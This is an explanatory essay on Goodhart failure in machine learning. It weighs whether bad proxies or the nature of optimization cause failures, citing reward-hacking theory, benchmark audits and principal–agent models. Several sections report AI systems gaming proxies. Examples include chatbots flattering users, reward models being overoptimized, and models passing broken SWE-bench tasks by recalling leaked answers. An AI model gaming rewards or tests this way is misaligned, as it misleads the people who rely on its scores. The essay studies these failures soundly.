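# Goodhart failure in machine learning: is the metric at fault, or the way learning systems work?

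## What a Goodhart failure is, and the two explanations of it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number that tracks something valuable tends to track it less well once people or machines try to raise the number. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated it in 1975 about central banks and the money supply. It applies to machine learning because a learning system improves by raising or lowering a number its designers chose, and that number is seldom what they care about. A chatbot that learns from user ratings can come to flatter its users. A model can score higher on a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, without improving at the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

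The *goal* is what a designer or institution wants, and usually nobody can measure it in full. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that a system optimizes in its place, such as a loss, a reward, or a test score. The *discrepancy* is the difference between proxy and goal for a given outcome, and *optimization pressure* is how hard a process selects for high values of the proxy. A *Goodhart failure* occurs when optimizing a proxy weakens or reverses its relation to the goal.

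Researchers explain such failures in two ways. On the *metric-based account*, they come from defects in particular proxies, and better proxies prevent them. On the *structural account*, they come from the form of proxy-optimizing systems and will occur whichever proxy the designers choose. Much of the dispute comes from loose wording, starting with the wording of Goodhart's law itself.

### Two wordings of the law

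In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and began to steer by the quantity of money, which looked easier to manage. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a central-banking blog's repost of a first-person encyclopedia entry that is apparently Goodhart's own, says that each country tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that July, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". According to the entry, he meant this as a humorous aside and based it on limited observation, whereas the Lucas critique was a more developed argument about how people respond to a change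 of policy.

The familiar version came two decades later, from another discipline. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from Goodhart through the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), Hoskin wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, Strathern reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her example was examinations. In a passage reproduced in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, she goes back to a 1792 proposal to mark all answers numerically, and observes that once human performance has a number, people can set targets for it. The more everyone expects good results, the less the results distinguish between candidates.

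Goodhart's sentence is about a relation between two quantities, which he says will *tend* to collapse, while Strathern's is about a single measure and is unqualified. Goodhart's central banker loses a means of control, because changing the money supply no longer changes inflation in the expected way, whereas Strathern's examiner loses a source of information. Neither sentence implies that results on the goal itself get worse. A school that drills every pupil for the examination might teach them more than before, while the marks become useless for ranking them.

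Writers on machine learning mostly use Strathern's version. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to benchmarks, whose scores stop correlating with ability when developers train on public data that includes the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model toward its raters' preferences.

### Why training always has a measure as its target

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer runs the model on some examples, compares the outputs with the right answers and computes a number called the loss, which is larger when the outputs are worse. It then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with more examples, often many thousands of times. In reinforcement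 learning, the model instead takes actions, such as making a move in a game or answering a question. A program computes a reward for each action, and the parameters are updated to make high-reward behavior more likely. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write both cases as one problem, minimizing an objective function over the parameters. Flipping the sign of a reward turns it into a loss.

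The designers' goals affect the parameters only through the data and the formula for the number being optimized. Strathern's condition, that the measure has become a target, therefore holds from the first step of training.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe a gap between goal and proxy even in ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. The goal is good average performance on unseen data from an unknown distribution, and the proxy is average performance on the training set. They count overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, as an instance of Goodhart's law.

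The gap is wider when nobody can write the goal down, as with a chatbot's helpfulness. Developers then collect human judgments of the chatbot's answers, train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgments, and optimize the chatbot for the reward model's score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the chatbot therefore maximizes a model of human judgment instead of the judgment itself. The reward model is a proxy for the judgments, which are already a proxy for helpfulness.

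Central banks had years of data from before they adopted their targets, so they could see a relation break down. Training has no such earlier period, so we have to define carefully what weakens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang imagine a large population of candidate models, such as networks with random starting parameters and a fixed amount of training. They compare the correlation between proxy and goal across the whole population with the correlation among only the candidates with the highest proxy values, say the top 1 percent.

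### Four mechanisms

The relation can weaken for quite different reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Selecting for an imperfect proxy selects for both the goal and the difference between the proxy and the goal, so the winner's score overstates how well it meets the goal. For example, a team that trains two hundred versions of a classifier and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck, and that version will probably score lower on new data.

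In *extremal* failure, selection moves the system into a region where the old relation between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a machine-learning model that fits a simple curve because the more complicated terms are tiny in the data at hand. Selecting for high predicted values then leads to places where those terms are large. They distinguish this from a change of regime, in which even a rule that is correct for the observed range fails beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit.

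*Causal* failure happens when the designer intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected with it, without affecting the goal. For example, even if careful answers tend to be long, rewarding length will produce longer answers that are no more careful.

*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own goals. Once sellers know how a ranking model scores web pages, they rewrite their pages to score well, and a high rank stops being a sign of a good page. Campbell's law, a related statement about the corruption of social indicators, falls in this category.

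The four kinds of failure often occur together, but some are much easier to detect early than others. Regressional error is present at any level of selection, so a designer can estimate it early. Extremal failure can be invisible under weak optimization and then appear "with little or no warning" (*Embedded Agency*, 2019) once the optimization is strong enough to enter a different domain.

### The normal case, worked through

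Suppose each item in a large pool, which could be models, job candidates or plans, has a goal value G and a discrepancy ξ. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is their sum, M = G + ξ. If an item scores 4 on the proxy, what goal value should we expect it to have?

G and ξ have identical distributions and enter the sum in the same way, so a high total gives no reason to credit one more than the other. Each has an expected value of 2. The general formula agrees, because the covariance of G and M is 1 and the variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2:

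E[G | M = m] = (Cov(G, M) / Var(M)) × m = m / 2

The proxy therefore overstates this item's goal value by two points. An item with a higher score still has a higher expected goal value, which is 3 for an item that scores 6. In a pool of a thousand items, the one with the top proxy score has an expected goal value of about 2.3, compared with about 3.2 for the item that is best on the goal itself and 0 for a random pick. Choosing by the proxy therefore falls almost a full point short of the best available item, but does more than two points better than choosing at random.

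A statistician who knows both variances can correct the overestimate by halving every score. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* describes regressional error as seemingly the easiest to beat, but it cautions that such a Bayesian estimate should be trusted only if the truth is among the hypotheses considered. The correction doesn't change the ranking, however, so the same item is still chosen and the shortfall remains.

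The example also shows that Strathern's complaint can be true even when selecting by the proxy yields high goal values. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 across the whole pool but about 0.30 within the top 1 percent by proxy score, so the proxy is a poor guide to differences among these finalists. Yet the finalists average about 1.9 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normal distributions the correlation goes to zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly, and they call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

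### Shortfall, decline, overoptimization

"Optimizing the proxy fails" can therefore mean three things. In a *shortfall*, the goal ends below the best that was attainable, though perhaps well above where it started. In a *decline*, the goal ends below where it started. In *overoptimization*, the goal first rises with the proxy, then peaks and falls while the proxy keeps rising.

Suppose the goal's value starts at 0 and the best attainable value is 3. If it climbs steadily to 2 during training, there is only a shortfall. If it climbs to 2.5 and then falls to 1, there is also overoptimization, but the designers are still better off than when they began. If it falls from the start and ends at −1, there is a decline without overoptimization, because it never rose. Decline and overoptimization each imply a shortfall, but neither implies the other.

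When there is only a shortfall, as in the normal case, designers should keep optimizing and look for a better proxy if one is easy to get. With overoptimization, they should stop near the point where the goal is best met, if they can find it. If optimizing the proxy moves the system further from the goal from the first step, they should not use the proxy at all.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported a well-known case of overoptimization in 2023. As *The Veto Variable* summarizes it, a reward model's score kept rising under optimization while performance measured by the reference standard peaked and then fell. The reference standard was a fixed reward model used in place of human labels, so extending the result to real human preferences is an inference.

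El-Mhamdi and Hoang grade Goodhart's law differently. They call it weak when further optimization of the proxy does nothing for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. "Strong" describes only how the goal changes as the proxy rises through its highest values. The harm can begin long after the goal has made large gains, so a reader who takes "strong" to mean an overall decline will think the finding more alarming than it is.

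### The two accounts as claims one can compare

The testable version of the metric-based account is that an identifiable defect in the proxy causes a Goodhart failure, and that a proxy without this defect would remove the failure even if the learning system and the optimization pressure stayed the same. The structural account is that any system that learns by optimizing a limited measure will show the failure, and that a new proxy only moves or delays it. An experiment could in principle distinguish the two by keeping the same learner, replacing the proxy with one that is better by a standard fixed in advance, and checking whether the failure disappears.

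The standard for judging a proxy has to be set in advance, because otherwise a defender of the metric-based account can call the proxy defective after every failure, and nothing could refute the claim. A defender of the structural account can also avoid refutation, by retreating to the shortfall. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that regressional error is unavoidable for any inexact measure. This structural claim is correct in their model, but in the normal case the error amounts to no more than a shortfall. For the form of extremal failure that comes from an oversimplified model, however, they hold that nothing fundamental prevents a sufficiently accurate estimator. Their taxonomy therefore supports the structural account for regressional error and the metric-based account for this form of extremal failure.

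Maier and colleagues defend a structural account. They argue that designers cannot fully translate their intent into a formal objective, and that training would miss the objective "regardless of the quality of its specification" because data, computing power and model capacity are finite. Both points, if true, establish a discrepancy, but a model can miss the optimum of its objective and still be far more useful than it was before training. The paper also concludes that strongly optimizing the proxy plausibly works against the goal by default. This much stronger claim needs added premises about the discrepancy, above all about whether its distribution has a *heavy tail*, with extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution.

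### Three meanings of "structural"

The word "structural" is confusing because it has a different meaning in each of three literatures. In the structural account, it means inherent in the form of the system, just as a shortfall is inherent in any choice based on a noisy score.

Economists call a model structural when its parameters describe how people make choices, so that it can predict how they will respond to an untried rule. Goodhart and Christopher Hennessy use the word in the title of a 2023 article, *Goodhart's law and machine learning: a structural perspective* (listed in LSE's *Goodhart, Charles*). A structural model is a tool for making better predictors, and someone can build one without thinking Goodhart failure is inevitable.

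The remaining use concerns causal structure, meaning which variables influence which. In a post for the research organization Convergence Analysis, Mateusz sorts the causes of Goodhart problems into errors of structure, function and randomness. An error of structure is a wrong belief about which variables exist or which ones influence others, such as the belief that length makes an answer careful. An error of function is a wrong belief about the form of the relationship between variables whose causal links are correctly identified; extremal failure is a special case. An error of randomness is a wrong belief about the distribution of the noise. Mateusz argues that all Goodhart problems stem from misunderstanding causal relationships, and that an agent that knew all the relevant facts and had enough computing power would not have them. Because better knowledge would correct a "structural error"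 in this sense, his thesis is closer to the metric-based account than to the structural one.

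## The case that particular metrics are at fault

The metric-based account needs a way to identify a defective proxy before anyone optimizes it. Psychologists have worked on the same problem for decades. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they write tests and collect evidence on whether the scores reflect the trait or something else, such as how well people read. On the metric-based account, losses, rewards and benchmarks are measuring instruments too, and researchers can find the bad ones and replace them.

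### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is how well a score supports claims about what its makers want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks for large language models, splitting each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric counts answers that exactly match the key.

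A benchmark can go wrong at any of these steps. An exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict performance on larger numbers. A model can lose points for breaking a strict answer format even when its mathematics is right. Problems can also start earlier, with the definition. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses a framework by Wallach and colleagues that separates a loose background concept, such as "safety", from the explicit definition a researcher draws from it, and both from the instrument and its measurements.

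Some evidence for validity comes from judgment, for example about whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. Other evidence is statistical. A test has *convergent validity* if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and *discriminant validity* if they agree less with those of tests of different things.

Few benchmarks come with much of this evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. The makers defined what they were trying to measure for 78.2% of them, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, since the reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. A benchmark that nobody has validated may still be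 a good one, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far when it concludes that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, for example, even though its makers did no error analysis.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran the statistical tests on a large scale. They collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. One of their cases is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't tell us. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

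Desai and colleagues checked whether BBQ accuracy reflects reasoning ability or bias. They took the average strength of its correlation with reasoning benchmarks and subtracted the average strength of its correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy behaves more like a reasoning test. A benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) passed the same check easily.

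The metric-based account needs evidence like this. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, and the check identifies it as a doubtful proxy without anyone having to train a model on it and see what goes wrong. Selecting models for BBQ accuracy would probably improve their reasoning but might not reduce their bias. However, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, the check doesn't control for general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks at once and could account for part of the correlation with reasoning.

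Combining many flawed benchmarks gives a better estimate of an ability only if their errors differ from one benchmark to the next, because adding benchmarks does not remove a bias they all share. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that even when every mathematics benchmark has its own problems, the law of large numbers should improve our estimate of mathematical ability as we add more of them. But Desai and colleagues found errors that benchmarks share. In a regression that included both factors, having the same scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than measuring the same concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

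Kearns also reports an error that benchmark scores share. Standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from many scores largely measure the size of the model. His method represents size separately, as an influence on ability, and treats each score as a noisy result of ability. It predicts scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data better than the alternative based on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from size. Pooling flawed proxies can therefore help, provided someone has found and modeled their shared error.

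Validity also depends on what we want to conclude from a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) asks researchers to state the intended inference and the conditions under which it holds. A GSM8K score is better evidence of skill in school mathematics than of logical reasoning in general. Even the inference about school mathematics holds only if the model hasn't already seen the questions. Bean and colleagues note that models do significantly worse on a fresh set of similar questions, which likely means that GSM8K's questions, or close variants, were in the training data.

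The condition may well have held when GSM8K came out. If so, the benchmark became a worse measure because people used it. Bean and colleagues expect contamination even when developers act in good faith, since a field that works on one benchmark for years will select methods that suit it. A defender of the structural account can argue that optimization produced this defect. Someone who blames the metric can reply that publishing the questions was a design decision, and that a benchmark with secret or freshly generated questions wouldn't have the defect. I think this reply is right about leaked questions but less convincing about the slow selection of methods, which can happen even if developers see only their scores.

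### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known repair of a proxy comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The goal was to find the patients who needed help most, but the label, the quantity the algorithm learned to predict, was the cost of each patient's care.

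At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Even an accurate prediction of cost would rank Black patients too low, because they had less access to care and health systems therefore spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

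They then changed the label. According to the trade publication HealthExec, retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%, and the researchers concluded that "label biases are fixable". (The 46.5% is an estimate for removing the disparity altogether, so it isn't the result of this retraining.)

This comes close to the experiment that would separate the two accounts. The researchers replaced the proxy and judged the result by how sick patients with the same score were, a standard that didn't depend on either label. Most of the failure went away, as the metric-based account predicts. Anyone who thinks that a new proxy only moves the failure has to explain where it went.

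One reason for caution is that health data are themselves a proxy. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer in which accidental injury and colonoscopy were among the factors in medical records that best predicted a stroke. Neither makes sense as a cause of strokes, but both are signs that a person uses health care a lot, and only people who see a doctor get a stroke diagnosis on their record. A health label built from such records could have a milder form of the cost label's defect.

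The second reason matters more for this dispute. Cost was already a poor proxy for illness before anyone trained the algorithm, and the algorithm learned that proxy faithfully. A Goodhart failure requires that training weaken the relation between the two, and nothing in the study suggests that it did. The case is therefore strong evidence that a better label can prevent harm, but much weaker evidence about whether that label would stay reliable under heavy optimization.

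### Faulty tests in two coding benchmarks

The SWE-bench coding benchmarks have been under that kind of pressure. Each task gives a model a description of a real bug or missing feature in an open-source project, and the model has to change the code. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the program still works. The model passes only if all the tests succeed.

In 2024, OpenAI repaired the SWE-bench benchmark by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original version and keeping 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set. At least six engineers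 reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description doesn't give, so an otherwise correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, the original programmer might have fixed three bugs at once when the task described only one.

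OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found about 82 of them faulty, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks and 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate should not be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tasks are overrepresented among those a good model fails. If the other 362 tasks were sound, a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%.

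This figure helps to explain why a benchmark with many bad tasks was useful for more than a year. When models solved a third of the tasks, the differences between their scores came mostly from sound tasks. At 80%, models solve nearly all the sound tasks, so the differences increasingly come from whether they happen to pass the faulty ones. A model can pass a faulty task by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled that a later release of the software had introduced a certain parameter, which the hidden tests required but the task description didn't. OpenAI also had a model question three others, from different companies, about the tasks. Each could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some descriptions.

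So the faults were there from the start, but they did the most damage at high scores. The same happens in the normal case, where the proxy separates candidates well across the whole pool but badly among the finalists. Those who blame the metric can explain this, since sound tests would have removed most of the discrepancy. But they have to give up the idea that a proxy is simply valid or invalid, because the same proxy can be good enough for weak models and useless for strong ones.

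OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 audited that too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, followed by two separate reviews of those tasks. In one, AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

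These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with the 59.4%. They could also be too low, because the two reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged. The top pass rate is higher than the share of sound tasks, so models must have passed some broken ones. For 9.4% of the benchmark, engineers chose lax tests that accepted incomplete solutions as the main fault. Overly strict tests lower the scores and lax tests raise them, so it is unclear whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

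The two audits found much the same faults, which weakens the objection that each repair brings a new failure. The replacement benchmark had the same defect as the original because its makers built it the same way. Both benchmarks take their tests from the history of open-source projects, where programmers wrote each test to check one particular change and could settle any ambiguity by talking to each other. OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch for testing models. Until such benchmarks have been in use for a while, the metric-based account won't have been fairly tested here.

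### Benchmarks that survived being targets

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law implies that a benchmark stops being a good measure once a whole field competes on it. In 2019, two research groups tested something close to this prediction.

Researchers in image recognition spent most of a decade trying to raise their accuracy on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Each time someone kept a method because it scored well on these images, they selected partly for luck. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on them. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection.

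Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just a little harder. If the drop were a Goodhart failure, caused by years of competition fitting the models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most competition. Instead, they tended to lose the least. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, and a gain on the old test went with a slightly larger gain on the new one.

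*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best predictor for a dataset. During a competition, teams can submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data. The final ranking uses another part, whose results they see only at the end, so a team that had merely fitted its model to the visible scores would drop in rank. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

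Later work has mostly made the first result seem less damaging to the benchmark. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop on ImageNet to how Recht's group had matched the difficulty of the new images to that of the old. The group had measured difficulty by the share of human annotators who agreed with an image's label. This share is noisy with only a few annotators per image, so new images that seemed as easy as the old ones were on average harder. This is regressional error in the replication itself. After a correction, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but designed to be very different from it, trained well-known model designs on it, and found that they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

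In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected more careful labels for the original images. The gains of recent models were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old, which suggests that the models had begun to learn the quirks of the original labeling. A new sample of images labeled by the same procedure can't reveal this, because its labels have the same quirks. The 2019 studies tested whether models had overfitted to particular test examples, but left open whether the labels measured the right thing.

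Even so, these studies rule out the unqualified version of Strathern's sentence. Thousands of researchers made ImageNet accuracy their target for years, and it still ranked models correctly. So becoming a target is not enough to ruin a measure, and when a targeted measure fails, we should look for a more specific cause. For language models, leaked test questions are an obvious candidate. Researchers competing on ImageNet didn't train their models on the test images, but a language model trained on much of the public internet may well have been trained on the test questions.

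### When two rewards disagree

A benchmark ranks finished models. A reward shapes a model during training, and here there is a theorem about when one reward can safely replace another. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider two rewards for the same environment, for example the true one and a proxy. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. J₁(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect under the first reward, and J₂(π) is the total under the second. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

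J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy and worsens the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*. A proxy is therefore hackable only with respect to a particular true reward and a particular set of policies.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose the true value of cleaning the attic is 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, while the proxy gives 1 point for each room. Any two rooms together are worth at least 2.5, which is more than any single room, so a plan with a higher proxy score never has a lower true value. This makes the proxy unhackable, even though it is crude. If the kitchen were worth 3, the proxy would be hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom would score more than cleaning only the kitchen (2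 points rather than 1) but be worth less (2.5 rather than 3).

With the first set of values, the rewards become hackable if the robot can act at random, even though neither reward function changes. Suppose policy A always cleans only the kitchen, for a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 2. Policy B always cleans the attic and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom too, for an expected proxy score of 1.5 and an expected true value of 1.75. B does better than A on the proxy but has a lower true value.

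The main theorem is that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may randomize), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.

The reason is geometric. We can describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The expected total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so if we treat policies as points in space, each reward increases fastest in a single direction. When that direction differs between two rewards, some small move raises one and lowers the other. Any set of policies that leaves room for small moves in every direction contains such a move. The only exceptions are when both rewards increase fastest in the same direction or when one of them is equal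 for all policies. Removing bad policies doesn't prevent the conflict, because the result still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one.

If the set of policies is finite and the policies don't all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies, which never randomize, in a finite environment. The proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies tie, just before they would swap places. A proxy taken from that point treats the two policies as equal and doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

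Defenders of the structural account can cite the main theorem. Any proxy that ranks policies differently from the goal will reverse the order of some pair, so improving the proxy doesn't prevent reversals unless it makes the proxy perfect. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that we therefore can't safely optimize them. They suggest limiting the optimization or the set of policies, or giving up reward optimization.

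But the theorem shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one or that the loss will be large. In the robot example, the loss is a quarter of a point. Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The theorem shows that reversals are always possible, but not that they normally happen, as the structural account requires.

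Defenders of the metric-based account can point out that under the definition, hackability is a matter of degree in practice, since one proxy may misrank far fewer policies than another. They can also point out that the positive result guarantees that safe imperfect proxies exist in some settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example. The paper starts with a flawed reward, corrects it with feedback, and proves that the corrected reward and the true one are unhackable relative to just two policies: the one that is best under the corrected reward and a reference policy. If the first policy beats the reference policy on the corrected reward, it can't do worse than the reference policy on the true reward. It may still fall short of the best achievable true reward, and the guarantee doesn't cover the policies that training passes through.

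However, the positive result supports the metric-based account less than it appears to. The proof constructs the safe proxy from the true reward, which designers would use directly if they had it. The robot's proxy also became unsafe because the robot could do more, while the metric stayed the same. If restricting what the system can do fixes the problem, then the metric alone wasn't at fault.

### Is deep learning a Goodhart failure by definition?

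Thomas and Uminsky seem at first to blame particular metrics, since most of their paper is a catalog of bad ones. English hospitals had a target for waiting times in emergency departments. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Essay-grading software gives high marks to computer-generated gibberish that contains sophisticated words. The bank Wells Fargo pressed its staff to sell each customer more products, and employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. As one would expect from such a list, Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics instead of one, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people whom the system will affect.

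They also make an argument that would apply to any metric. Since training consists of reducing a loss, they argue, "by definition, deep learning is a process in which a measure is the target". Together with Strathern's sentence, this seems to imply that every deep-learning system optimizes a bad measure. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019), the blog post that the paper grew out of, doesn't include this argument. In it, Thomas says that she isn't opposed to metrics but worries about overemphasis on them.

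The premise about training is true of every loss, however well designed. But the conclusion also requires Strathern's sentence to be a universal law, and ImageNet is a counterexample. The paper's own cases aren't enough to support the conclusion, because in most of them hospital managers, teachers or bank employees distort the number. Thomas and Uminsky say they are mainly interested in systems that mix human and algorithmic behavior. A bank clerk who opens a fake account knows what the number is for and cheats anyway, so a separate argument is needed to show that gradual changes to a model's parameters have a similar effect.

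Thomas and Uminsky infer only that AI probably heightens the risks of optimizing metrics. This falls short of the strong conclusion because it is a claim about likelihood and leaves room for better and worse metrics. Their first remedy, which fits this reading, is to avoid combining several metrics into a single score. Standard training needs a single number to minimize, so their advice applies to the people who decide whether to deploy or change a system, and the training process still has one target. I read them as holding that the way learning systems work creates the exposure to Goodhart failure, while the metric affects how bad the failure gets. Establishing the full structural account would also require showing that any single number must leave out something that matters, and that optimization will then damage what it leaves out.

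## The case that incomplete evaluation makes failure unavoidable

Few people would dispute that proxies for goals such as health or helpfulness leave out something that matters. It is harder to show that optimizing a proxy damages what it omits. Two mathematical models are meant to show this. In one, an optimizer changes the world with limited resources. In the other, an AI system divides limited effort among the qualities of its output.

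Both models borrow the *principal–agent problem* from economics, which is the difficulty of getting an agent, such as an employee, to serve the aims of a principal, such as an employer. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already compared the designers of AI systems with people who draft contracts. Both have to turn their intentions into workable terms, and both leave gaps.

### What happens to the features a proxy omits

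*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) represents a state of the world as a list of L numbers, called features. The goal increases with every feature. The designers can't write down the whole goal, so they give the optimizer a proxy that depends on only J of the features, where J < L. The proxy increases with every feature it includes.

Resources are limited, which is represented by a cost function C that rises whenever any feature rises. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The optimizer changes the state gradually and may take any path through possible states, as long as the proxy eventually reaches its highest possible value.

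The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends up at its floor. To prove this, suppose the process settled with some omitted feature still above its floor. Lowering that feature a little would reduce the cost without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on it. That would leave room to raise a feature the proxy does include, giving a possible state with a higher proxy value. So the process hadn't reached the maximum.

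The proof assumes nothing about the optimizer except that it finishes optimizing. It also assumes that raising any feature takes more resources, so lowering one always frees resources for the others. This rules out cases where an omitted feature helps to produce an included one, which sometimes occur in practice. For example, if miserable viewers stop watching, a video service can't reduce their well-being to the minimum without losing advertising revenue, and the proof no longer applies.

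Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation service. Its four features are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the optimizer raises the proxy, the goal rises, levels off and then falls quickly.

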